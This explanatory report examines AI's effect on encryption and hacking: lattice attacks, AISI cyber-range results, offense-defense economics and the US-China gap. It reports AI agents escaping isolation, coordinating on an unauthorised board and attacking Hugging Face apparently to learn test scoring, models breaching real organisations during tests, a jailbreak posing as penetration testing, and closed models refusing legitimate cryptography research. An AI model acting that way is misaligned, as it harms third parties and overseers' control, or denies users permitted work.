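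Cryptographers had long worried that such a pattern might also help an attacker. ML-KEM's designers thought it safe to analyse the scheme as though the pattern were absent. In a passage quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), they wrote that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". The new attack does use this structure, and one reviewer told NPR that this was a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

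Anthropic calls the attack asymptotically faster than earlier ones, which means that it takes less work once the problem is large enough. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Engelberts, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best practical attacks on lattices take exponential time. Adding a fixed number of dimensions therefore multiplies the work. The new attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly but can start from a very high level. The formulas in this table are invented but have the right general shape, and n is the size of the problem.

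| Size n | Exponential method, 2^(n/2) operations | Quasi-polynomial method, 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²) operations |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3136 |

The new method is hopelessly slow at block size 256 and far faster than older methods at 16,384, although none of them would ever finish. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of size 256 and add more blocks to increase security, so they never reach the sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

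The main outside review came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers that includes Green and Vaikuntanathan. Anthropic had shared the results with several of its members on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the scale of the attack as "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

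The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. A quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than this attack needs, so delaying the move would leave people less protected. According to Martin, ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older algorithm.

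CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but to threaten ML-KEM they would have to bring the exponent down from more than 1,000 to well under 150. The attack on HAWK-512 lowered its exponent by only 42. Small refinements are unlikely to achieve so large a reduction, but a new idea might. Justin Drake, a researcher on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called the attack impractical but warned that "history points to large constants melting," The Block reports. Anthropic itself called the result "a limited signal" that somebody might later find weaknesses in structured lattices.

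In a footnote, CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Their running time is asymptotically only slightly better than exponential, and CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would need at real key sizes.

No human mathematician had independently checked Anthropic's proofs when the papers came out. The company also published versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody must still check that this statement means the same as the claim in the paper, and only AI models had done so.

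### The undisclosed discovery

The two statements of 2 December seem to contradict each other. The NSA said that the AI companies' discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement, the NSA and its two partner agencies said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

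Both can be true. The joint statement denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. A weakness in elliptic curves could affect most of the internet but require a machine nobody has built yet, while another weakness might be usable today but only against a few unusual systems. The NSA was also addressing a different audience, the people who run classified and military networks, where a message may have to stay secret for decades.

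A US official told The Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Hindustan Times, that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers. The official would not say which companies had made the disclosures. Many readers had assumed that the warning was about the lattice papers, but Matishak and Martin had already found the connection unclear, and noted that the NSA had referred to several companies and left its advice on lattice standards unchanged.

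The public therefore knows that more than one AI company told the government about a weakness in encryption now in use, but not which algorithm is affected, how many bits of security it has lost, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the weakness allows a practical break or is something like the attack on seven rounds of AES.

The NSA suggested that operators of classified US networks who could not upgrade at once might use 3,072-bit RSA for the time being. This would be terrible advice if the agency knew of a very fast way to factor large numbers, because slightly longer keys would hardly slow an attacker down. The NSA might mislead the public to protect a secret, but it has little reason to mislead these operators. An attack that fast therefore seems unlikely, though a modest improvement is still possible.

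256-bit elliptic curves have drawn more suspicion. The experts who told The Wall Street Journal that quantum computers might soon threaten these curves also saw the warning as a sign that AI was increasing the risk, which it could do by reducing the size of the quantum computer needed. The NSA also told operators to remove some methods that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, which fits this theory, though it did not say that anyone had broken them. It does not currently approve those methods for classified systems, so it could have wanted them removed anyway.

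Hours before Anthropic released its papers, two Democratic members of Congress asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials on AI's potential to break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Germany's cybersecurity agency told AFP that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* adds that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". If that is right, OpenAI thinks a break is plausible enough to be dangerous, though it has not necessarily found one.

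It also makes the absence of announced breaks harder to interpret. If a laboratory had spent millions of dollars attacking elliptic curves and failed, that would be reassuring, but laboratories mostly announce successes. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, has urged them to publish failed attacks too, and CIRG wants them to report how much effort they put into attacking each system. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether the best AI has failed to break RSA or nobody has seriously tried.

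### Minicrypt and the end of public-key encryption

Govind Pimpale's commentary for AI Frontiers considers a much larger failure, in which AI defeats public-key encryption altogether. He starts from Impagliazzo's five worlds, any of which might be ours. Useful encryption is impossible in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland. Minicrypt has symmetric encryption but no public-key encryption, and Cryptomania has both.

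Most experts think we live in one of the last two. Our world looks like Cryptomania, but only because nobody has found attacks on the public-key schemes we use. Pimpale thinks AI might find them. He quotes Schneier, who compares the danger to aliens with better mathematics than ours. Schneier thinks such aliens might defeat public-key encryption because it is "all number theory", but he cannot imagine them defeating symmetric ciphers, which are "so much nonlinear muddle".

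Pimpale gives several reasons to take the possibility seriously. An attack either recovers the key or it doesn't, so laboratories can train a model by rewarding it for success, as they already do for programming and mathematics. They can also start the model on a weakened cipher and gradually strengthen it. Few people have done this work. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps only a few hundred study any one branch of post-quantum encryption. Thousands of copies of a model could also try dull ideas that no professor would spend a year on.

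AI could make public-key encryption unreliable without proving it impossible. Pimpale cites NIST's estimate that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If AI broke each new scheme five years after its release and people needed 15 years to replace it, most of them would always be using a broken scheme. In practice, they might be no better off than in Minicrypt, the hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible.

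The first reply is that the evidence so far is about particular schemes. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK used a symmetry peculiar to that scheme, and it does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme. Anthropic's quantum attack depends on the repeating pattern in structured lattices. Designers can remove that pattern, though doing so makes keys larger, and CIRG regards Anthropic's other results as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. AI has therefore strengthened one of the main reasons to think that we live in Cryptomania.

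Pimpale's point about easy checking applies only to attacks that can be run to completion, such as the one on HAWK-256. A laboratory can't reward a model for recovering a full-strength key if the attempt would take millions of years. It can train the model on small versions of a scheme, but an attack on a small version may not work on a large one. It can also reward the model for describing a faster method without running it, but then somebody has to check that the method would work.

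A mathematical breakthrough may not be usable in practice either. Knodel makes this point about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes, it would be a catastrophe for cryptography in theory, but the effect on real encryption would depend on how fast the new methods ran. The lattice attack is a small example of this.

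Aaronson told AFP that "it would be a miracle" if all our cryptography came through unscathed, and he is probably right. But Minicrypt requires every public-key scheme to fail, including ones not yet invented, which AI can help design. The results of 2026 are good evidence that some schemes will fall, perhaps including important ones, but weak evidence for Minicrypt. Pimpale's practical version of the danger is more convincing because it requires only that breaks come faster than repairs, although hybrids make it less likely.

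Even in Minicrypt, strangers could get a little secrecy. In a method that Ralph Merkle devised in 1974, the bank sends the laptop a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and hides a different key and serial number. The laptop solves one at random and announces its serial number, so the bank knows which key to use. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that number, so she must solve half a million of them on average, which takes 500 billion steps. But to make her do 2^128 steps, the laptop would have to do about 2^64, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second.

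Pimpale therefore expects people to rely on trusted intermediaries that hand out keys in physical form, much as phone companies do with SIM cards. An intermediary could read its customers' messages, and a government could order it to. He compares this with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American proposal for telephone encryption whose keys the government would hold. To reduce the danger, he suggests splitting the job among five providers in different countries, at least three of which would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. He wants engineers to build the system now rather than in a rush if new results suggest that we are heading for Minicrypt.

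Armies and intelligence services would cope with Minicrypt more easily than banks or ordinary internet users, because they have couriers and already know whom they need to talk to. If China suspected that the United States could defeat all public-key encryption, it could start delivering symmetric keys by hand to its embassies and missile bases. This would be expensive but would require no new mathematics. Neither country could do the same for a billion people who shop and bank online.

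## Whether AI can get around encryption by breaking into software

A spy can get hold of encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. Schneier points out that cryptography has to be written into software, run on a computer, connected to a network and used by people, and that each of these steps introduces weaknesses. By December 2026, there was much better evidence that AI could exploit such weaknesses than that it could break the mathematics behind encryption.

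### Reading messages without breaking the cipher

Encrypted messages are readable on the sender's and recipient's devices, and a phone running an encrypted chat app also keeps the app's keys in memory. An attacker who controls the phone can copy the messages and the keys, and a 256-bit key is as easy to copy as a 128-bit one.

Encryption code can also contain mistakes. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some code that seemed unnecessary. As a result, for nearly two years Debian chose each type of key from only about 32,000 possibilities, so keys of the right length had about 15 bits of security. In 2014 Apple found that one accidentally repeated line of code had made iPhones and Macs skip a signature check when they connected to websites. An attacker on the same network could pose as a user's bank without forging a signature.

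Hacking can't fully replace codebreaking, because the attacker has to reach each target and usually can't read old recordings of internet traffic. But he can read files that nobody ever sent over a network, and he can change or destroy things.

### From one flaw to a whole network

An attacker first has to find a flaw in a program, such as a mistake in how it handles unusual input. Many flaws only crash the program, so he must then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what he wants. If this works on a computer that can be reached from the internet, he gains access to it, often with only an ordinary user's rights. He looks for another flaw or a careless setting that gives him administrator rights, then collects passwords from that computer and uses them to log in to others. Eventually he may reach the machines that control the rest of the network. He also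 has to avoid detection or finish before the defenders can respond.

An AI that excels at finding flaws might still fail at one of the later stages. Researchers test whether a model can complete the whole sequence by having it attack a cyber range, a simulated network where it can't hurt anyone.

### What British testers measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether AI models can carry out a cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with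 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

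A small improvement in reliability at each step can make a large difference over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time, and a model that finished 6 times in 10 would succeed about 98 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but this effect helps explain how AI can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

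AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

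These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of those, so the test could no longer measure their limits. AISI also gave the models much less computing time per task than a determined attacker could use. The models are clearly improving, but the doubling time of 4.7 months is not precise enough to rely on as an exact figure.

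AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers planted no attack route in it. The network had software to detect attacks, kept research systems separate from the rest of the company and signed or encrypted its internal traffic. To succeed, a model had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse to log in.

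On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

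*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into a network despite its encrypted internal traffic. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

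### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical". A model gets this rating if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this standard, and in September it concluded that the model did.

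The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. SecurityWeek reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, and found two zero-days during another evaluation. It escaped from a browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to stop a website from controlling the computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

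A company might exaggerate its model's abilities to impress customers, but this rating also required OpenAI to add safeguards before release. AISI's later result gives the rating some outside support, because Zero Energy gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The result is weaker support for the claim about real-world critical systems, because the target was a simulation.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. In OpenAI's tests with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it, or trick it into ignoring its rules, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded against Astra, although a company can also watch for suspicious customers and block them. A government that built or stole such a model could run it without the safeguards.

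### A simulated network and a defended one

No security team guarded either of the company networks that AISI simulated. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody to investigate warnings or disconnect a computer. If a security team had a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder each hour, it would catch a 15-hour attack about four times in five, but a five-hour attack only about two times in five. A faster AI would therefore be harder to stop even if it were no stealthier.

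Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the setup let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. That may matter because the models had to obtain a password hash.

In other ways a real company might be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no careless employees and no forgotten old servers. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security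 team. AISI described its findings as a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Criminals and spies are already using AI to attack real networks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and were faster, cheaper and more persistent than ordinary attackers, but had no new abilities.

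There is good evidence that AI can break into poorly defended networks, and fairly good evidence that it can break into better-defended ones that nobody is monitoring. People who want the United States to win the race so that it can disable China's military need to show that AI can do more than this, because armies monitor their most important networks and disconnect some of them from the internet. A state's own hackers could help the AI past some of these obstacles, but AISI did not measure how much a model helps a skilled human attacker.

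### Who gains when flaws become cheap to find

Schneier notes that in computer security, the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders overnight. He thinks it is unclear who will win now that AI can find flaws and write exploits so well. The answer depends largely on how much effort it takes to find flaws, exploit them, write repairs and install them.

Suppose a criminal gang expects to make $2,500 on average by breaking into a small clinic. If it has to hire experts for $20,000, the clinic is safe because the attack would lose money. But if an AI can do the job for $168, the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, the attack becomes profitable, even if the clinic's software is no less secure than before.

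Making flaws cheaper to find also helps the clinic's software supplier, but finding the flaw may be a small part of what defenders spend. If 5,000 clinics each spend $1,000 testing and installing the repair, they spend $5 million in total. Cutting the cost of finding the flaw from $20,000 to $200 would reduce the defenders' total spending by less than 1%.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) includes a model of software flaws in which extra investment by both attackers and defenders favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. To see why, suppose a program contains ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. The defender immediately repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker needs to find one that the defender missed.

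| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When the attacker and defender are both bad at finding software flaws, the attacker usually finds none. As both improve, the attacker starts to find flaws that the defender has missed. When both are extremely good at it, the defender has already found and fixed nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

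AI lets both attackers and defenders do more searching for software flaws with the same resources. Most software probably still has many flaws that nobody has found. Information Age reports that NOVA, an automated system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 14,090 previously unknown flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, an average of about 3.6 per project. These projects publish their code, so an attacker with a similar tool could search it too.

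Software may also never reach the bottom row. The example assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding new code, and they can now use AI to write it much faster. It also assumes instant repairs, but a clinic may be slow to install them. Publishing a repair may even leave that clinic worse off, because attackers can study the repair to learn what was wrong.

Attackers now move quickly after somebody discovers a flaw. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of the demonstration attacks it observed in the first half of 2026 appeared within 48 hours of the flaw's discovery, according to Information Age. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the NCSC also urged speed in December, when it told organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days.

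A country that searches for flaws better than its rival gets much better odds. If the United States finds 90 percent of the flaws and China finds 50 percent, China's chance of knowing a flaw that the United States hasn't repaired falls from 94 to 40 percent. The United States is almost certain to know one that China hasn't found. But publishing the repairs would protect China too, so the United States can't get the full benefit of its lead for both defense and offense.

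### Giving defenders a head start

Some AI developers have tried to make software more secure by giving defenders their best models first. Firefox's makers got early access to Mythos Preview, and repairs to the browser then surged. That surge is better evidence of improved security than a count of flaws found, because a flaw endangers users until somebody repairs it.

Fixing the flaws NOVA found could still take a lot of work. Information Age does not say how many of the 14,090 have been fixed. If each took a day to check and fix, the whole list would take one programmer 56 years. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time, and a programme that gives them a list of flaws without money or help could leave them with more work than they can do.

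AI can write some of the repairs. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a competition in which automated systems searched real programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for them. Planted flaws may be easier to find and repair than natural ones, but an AI that supplies a repair with its report saves the program's maintainers much of the work.

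Installing fixes is harder to automate. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to check that a fix won't stop a scanner from working, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown. A head start of a few weeks could therefore protect most Firefox users while leaving much of a country's critical infrastructure exposed. The argument for getting AI first to fix vulnerabilities is strongest for software whose makers can update it quickly.

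### Hugging Face and the trouble with holding a capability

Giving a model to defenders first works only if its developer can control it. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to do so. During a test of hacking ability, its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

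METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved.

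Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

OpenAI owned the models and computers behind the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not choose to attack and took a week after the attack ended to work out what had happened. It therefore lacked the control that a country is supposed to have over a capability it holds, which is to decide when to use it and against whom. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from an American company's systems and heard no explanation for days. They might reasonably have treated it as deliberate.

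An accidental attack can also reveal the capability to its victims. Their engineers might work out from network records which flaws the agents used, and could then repair those flaws or use them against somebody else. A method of attacking a cipher carries less of this risk because it does nothing until somebody runs it.

Better precautions should help. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. It separately monitored the models to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A government could take the same precautions while developing such a system or using it to search its own code. But to attack a rival's network, it would eventually have to let the system reach computers outside the laboratory.

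## How long a lead over China would last

If the United States had an AI that could break into well-defended networks, its advantage would last only until China had one as good. Bessent estimated a gap of three to six months for AI in general. The gap may be different for hacking and for codebreaking, and the evidence is weakest for codebreaking.

### General ability

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. They give a Chinese model a set of tests, then look up when an American model first reached the same score. If a Chinese model released in July scores 60, and the first American model to score 60 came out that January, China is six months behind.

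In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) combined the results of many tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of the best Chinese models, about eight months behind the frontier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, uses other organisations' data to put the gap between proprietary and open-weight models at four to eight months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and most of the best ones are now Chinese. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, though still behind the best American models.

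These estimates cover only models the testers could access. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude for its lattice papers, so the best American systems may be further ahead than the public ones suggest. A Chinese company or ministry could also have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

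### Hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. On individual tasks and simulated networks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Decoder reports that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that AISI thinks defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

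A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. NIST estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, which also reports results from Anthropic and the security company Irregular. Z.ai's own scores, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, suggest that the gap depends heavily on the task.

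| Test | Who ran it | Chinese model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attacks developed in six hours (ExploitGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Attempts that produced a working attack | Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos: 14% |
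| Multi-stage attacks completed | Irregular | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completes only about half as many attacks. That gap might not matter much to a government with skilled hackers, who could write attacks for the flaws the AI found. It would matter more if China wanted AI to attack thousands of targets with little human help.

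Government testers at CAISI found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites and scores them on how far they get towards taking control. CAISI reports scores of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code.

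Even GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws may overstate its ability. Irregular examined some of the model's successes in open-source software and found that about 80 percent relied partly on code memorised from training, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may therefore have recognised some flaws instead of discovering them, and it would do worse on a program that wasn't in its training data.

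The Israeli security company A Security avoided this problem by building new web applications and planting flaws in them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI that the company tested. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the American models, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Planted flaws in small web applications are fairly easy to find, but the United States may have no lead in this kind of work.

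Chinese companies also make claims that outsiders can't easily check. The security company 360 says that a system of cooperating AI agents helped it win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. It also says the system found close to 1,000 flaws, including more than 50 serious ones in products such as Windows, Office and Android. Fixed Intel reports that 360 credits one of its agents with finding a critical flaw in Office. That flaw is real, but the rest of the evidence comes mainly from 360, which sells security products. To compare the system with an American one, outsiders would need to know how many of the flaws were new, how many the software makers had confirmed and how much human experts had helped. They would need the same information about 360's Tulongfeng system.

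A Chinese group may have benefited directly from American AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. They got Claude to help by falsely presenting the attacks as a security company's tests of a client's defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

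Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as novel as Anthropic claimed. The company had not published the technical details others would need to check its story or the link to China, and the hackers had mostly used familiar tools. Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets. Still, a foreign hacker can open an account with an American AI company, so the country with the best model may not be the only one using it.

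All these estimates of the gap predate December, when AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The American lead in carrying out whole attacks may therefore have grown since the summer, though the next Chinese release could narrow it.

### Codebreaking

No testing body has published an estimate, in months, of the US lead over China in codebreaking. American companies have announced the most important results, including the attack on HAWK and the lattice papers. Claude also has an edge on *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. *CryptanalysisBench* tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 alongside four American models, and the new attacks it singles out, on KINDI and SpoC, came from Claude models.

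But Chinese cryptographers are among the best in the world. Xiaoyun Wang of Tsinghua University became famous for breaking MD5, a once common way of producing a file's fingerprint. On 20 November 2026 her group reported 13 results that AI agents had produced. Running the models cost less than $1,000 in total. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe solving a public challenge that had been open since 2011. They found two messages with the same fingerprint under a six-round version of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, and reduced the work from about 2^80 operations to about 2^49.

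SHA-3 itself uses 24 rounds and a larger internal state, so it is safe from this attack. The group's AES results also concern making fingerprints, where there is no secret key to recover, and they don't help anyone read messages. The work does show that a Chinese university can apply AI to hard codebreaking problems and get results that anyone can check in a moment.

Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models together with ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so we can't judge from their results how good the Chinese models are alone. They complain that closed models often refused to continue partway through legitimate research, and found open-weight ones more reliable. A company that makes its model refuse to attack ciphers may push foreign cryptographers towards a slightly weaker model that will do the work.

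A study of China's future cryptographic standards provides more evidence about Chinese models, though less than its headline numbers suggest. China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards began accepting proposals in October 2025, and China published 119 of them for testing in September 2026. On 30 November, researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China reported 556 flaws from the first two months. They credited Chinese models with 63 of these and rated 25 of those 63 critical. A Z.ai model accounted for 56 of the 63. These figures come from Boursorama's *Les modèles d'IA chinois contribuent à détecter les failles de chiffrement*, a translated Reuters article, which also reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory's model helped researchers find flaws in three proposals.

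Chinese models therefore found about one in nine of the flaws. That ratio would fairly measure their ability only if the researchers had used every model equally and given each the same chance to find a flaw first.

Flaws in new proposals are also weak evidence about the security of the encryption that banks use today. Designers submit proposals to a competition so that others can attack them, and many fail. When NIST published 69 post-quantum candidates in December 2017, cryptographers broke several within weeks, without any help from AI. AES has survived more than 25 years of attacks. The researchers also counted mistakes in the Chinese proposals' sample software, which a designer can often correct in an afternoon without changing the mathematics. Finding 25 critical flaws in such proposals is useful and should make China's eventual standards stronger, but it doesn't bring anyone measurably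 closer to breaking AES or elliptic curves.

Public evidence suggests that American companies lead in codebreaking, by an unknown margin. It does not cover the NSA or its Chinese counterparts, which may have hired the best people and have strong reasons not to publish.

### How a lead leaks away

A rival can catch up by stealing the model or its discoveries, learning from its answers, downloading a similar model, or making the same discoveries independently. It can also sabotage the leader.

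A large model is difficult to steal and use. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 22 hours to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A laboratory can limit how much data leaves its computers and watch for large transfers. A thief in China would also need enough powerful chips to run the model, and American export controls are meant to keep those chips out of the country. But a thief with the weights and the chips could use the model indefinitely.

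A codebreaking method might take up 100 kilobytes, one ten-millionth the size of the model that found it. A limit on data transfers would not stop it from leaking, because an employee could memorize the main idea. The method may also run on ordinary computers. To keep it secret, a government would have to restrict who knew about it, which gets harder once several companies and their outside reviewers have been involved.

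Even a hint about where to look can help cryptographers find a weakness. The people who attacked HAWK looked at a part of the design that others had already called suspicious. The NSA's list of methods to remove from classified networks, together with its warning that AI companies had found something, gives Chinese cryptographers a similar hint. It would be hard to warn American banks without giving China the same hint.

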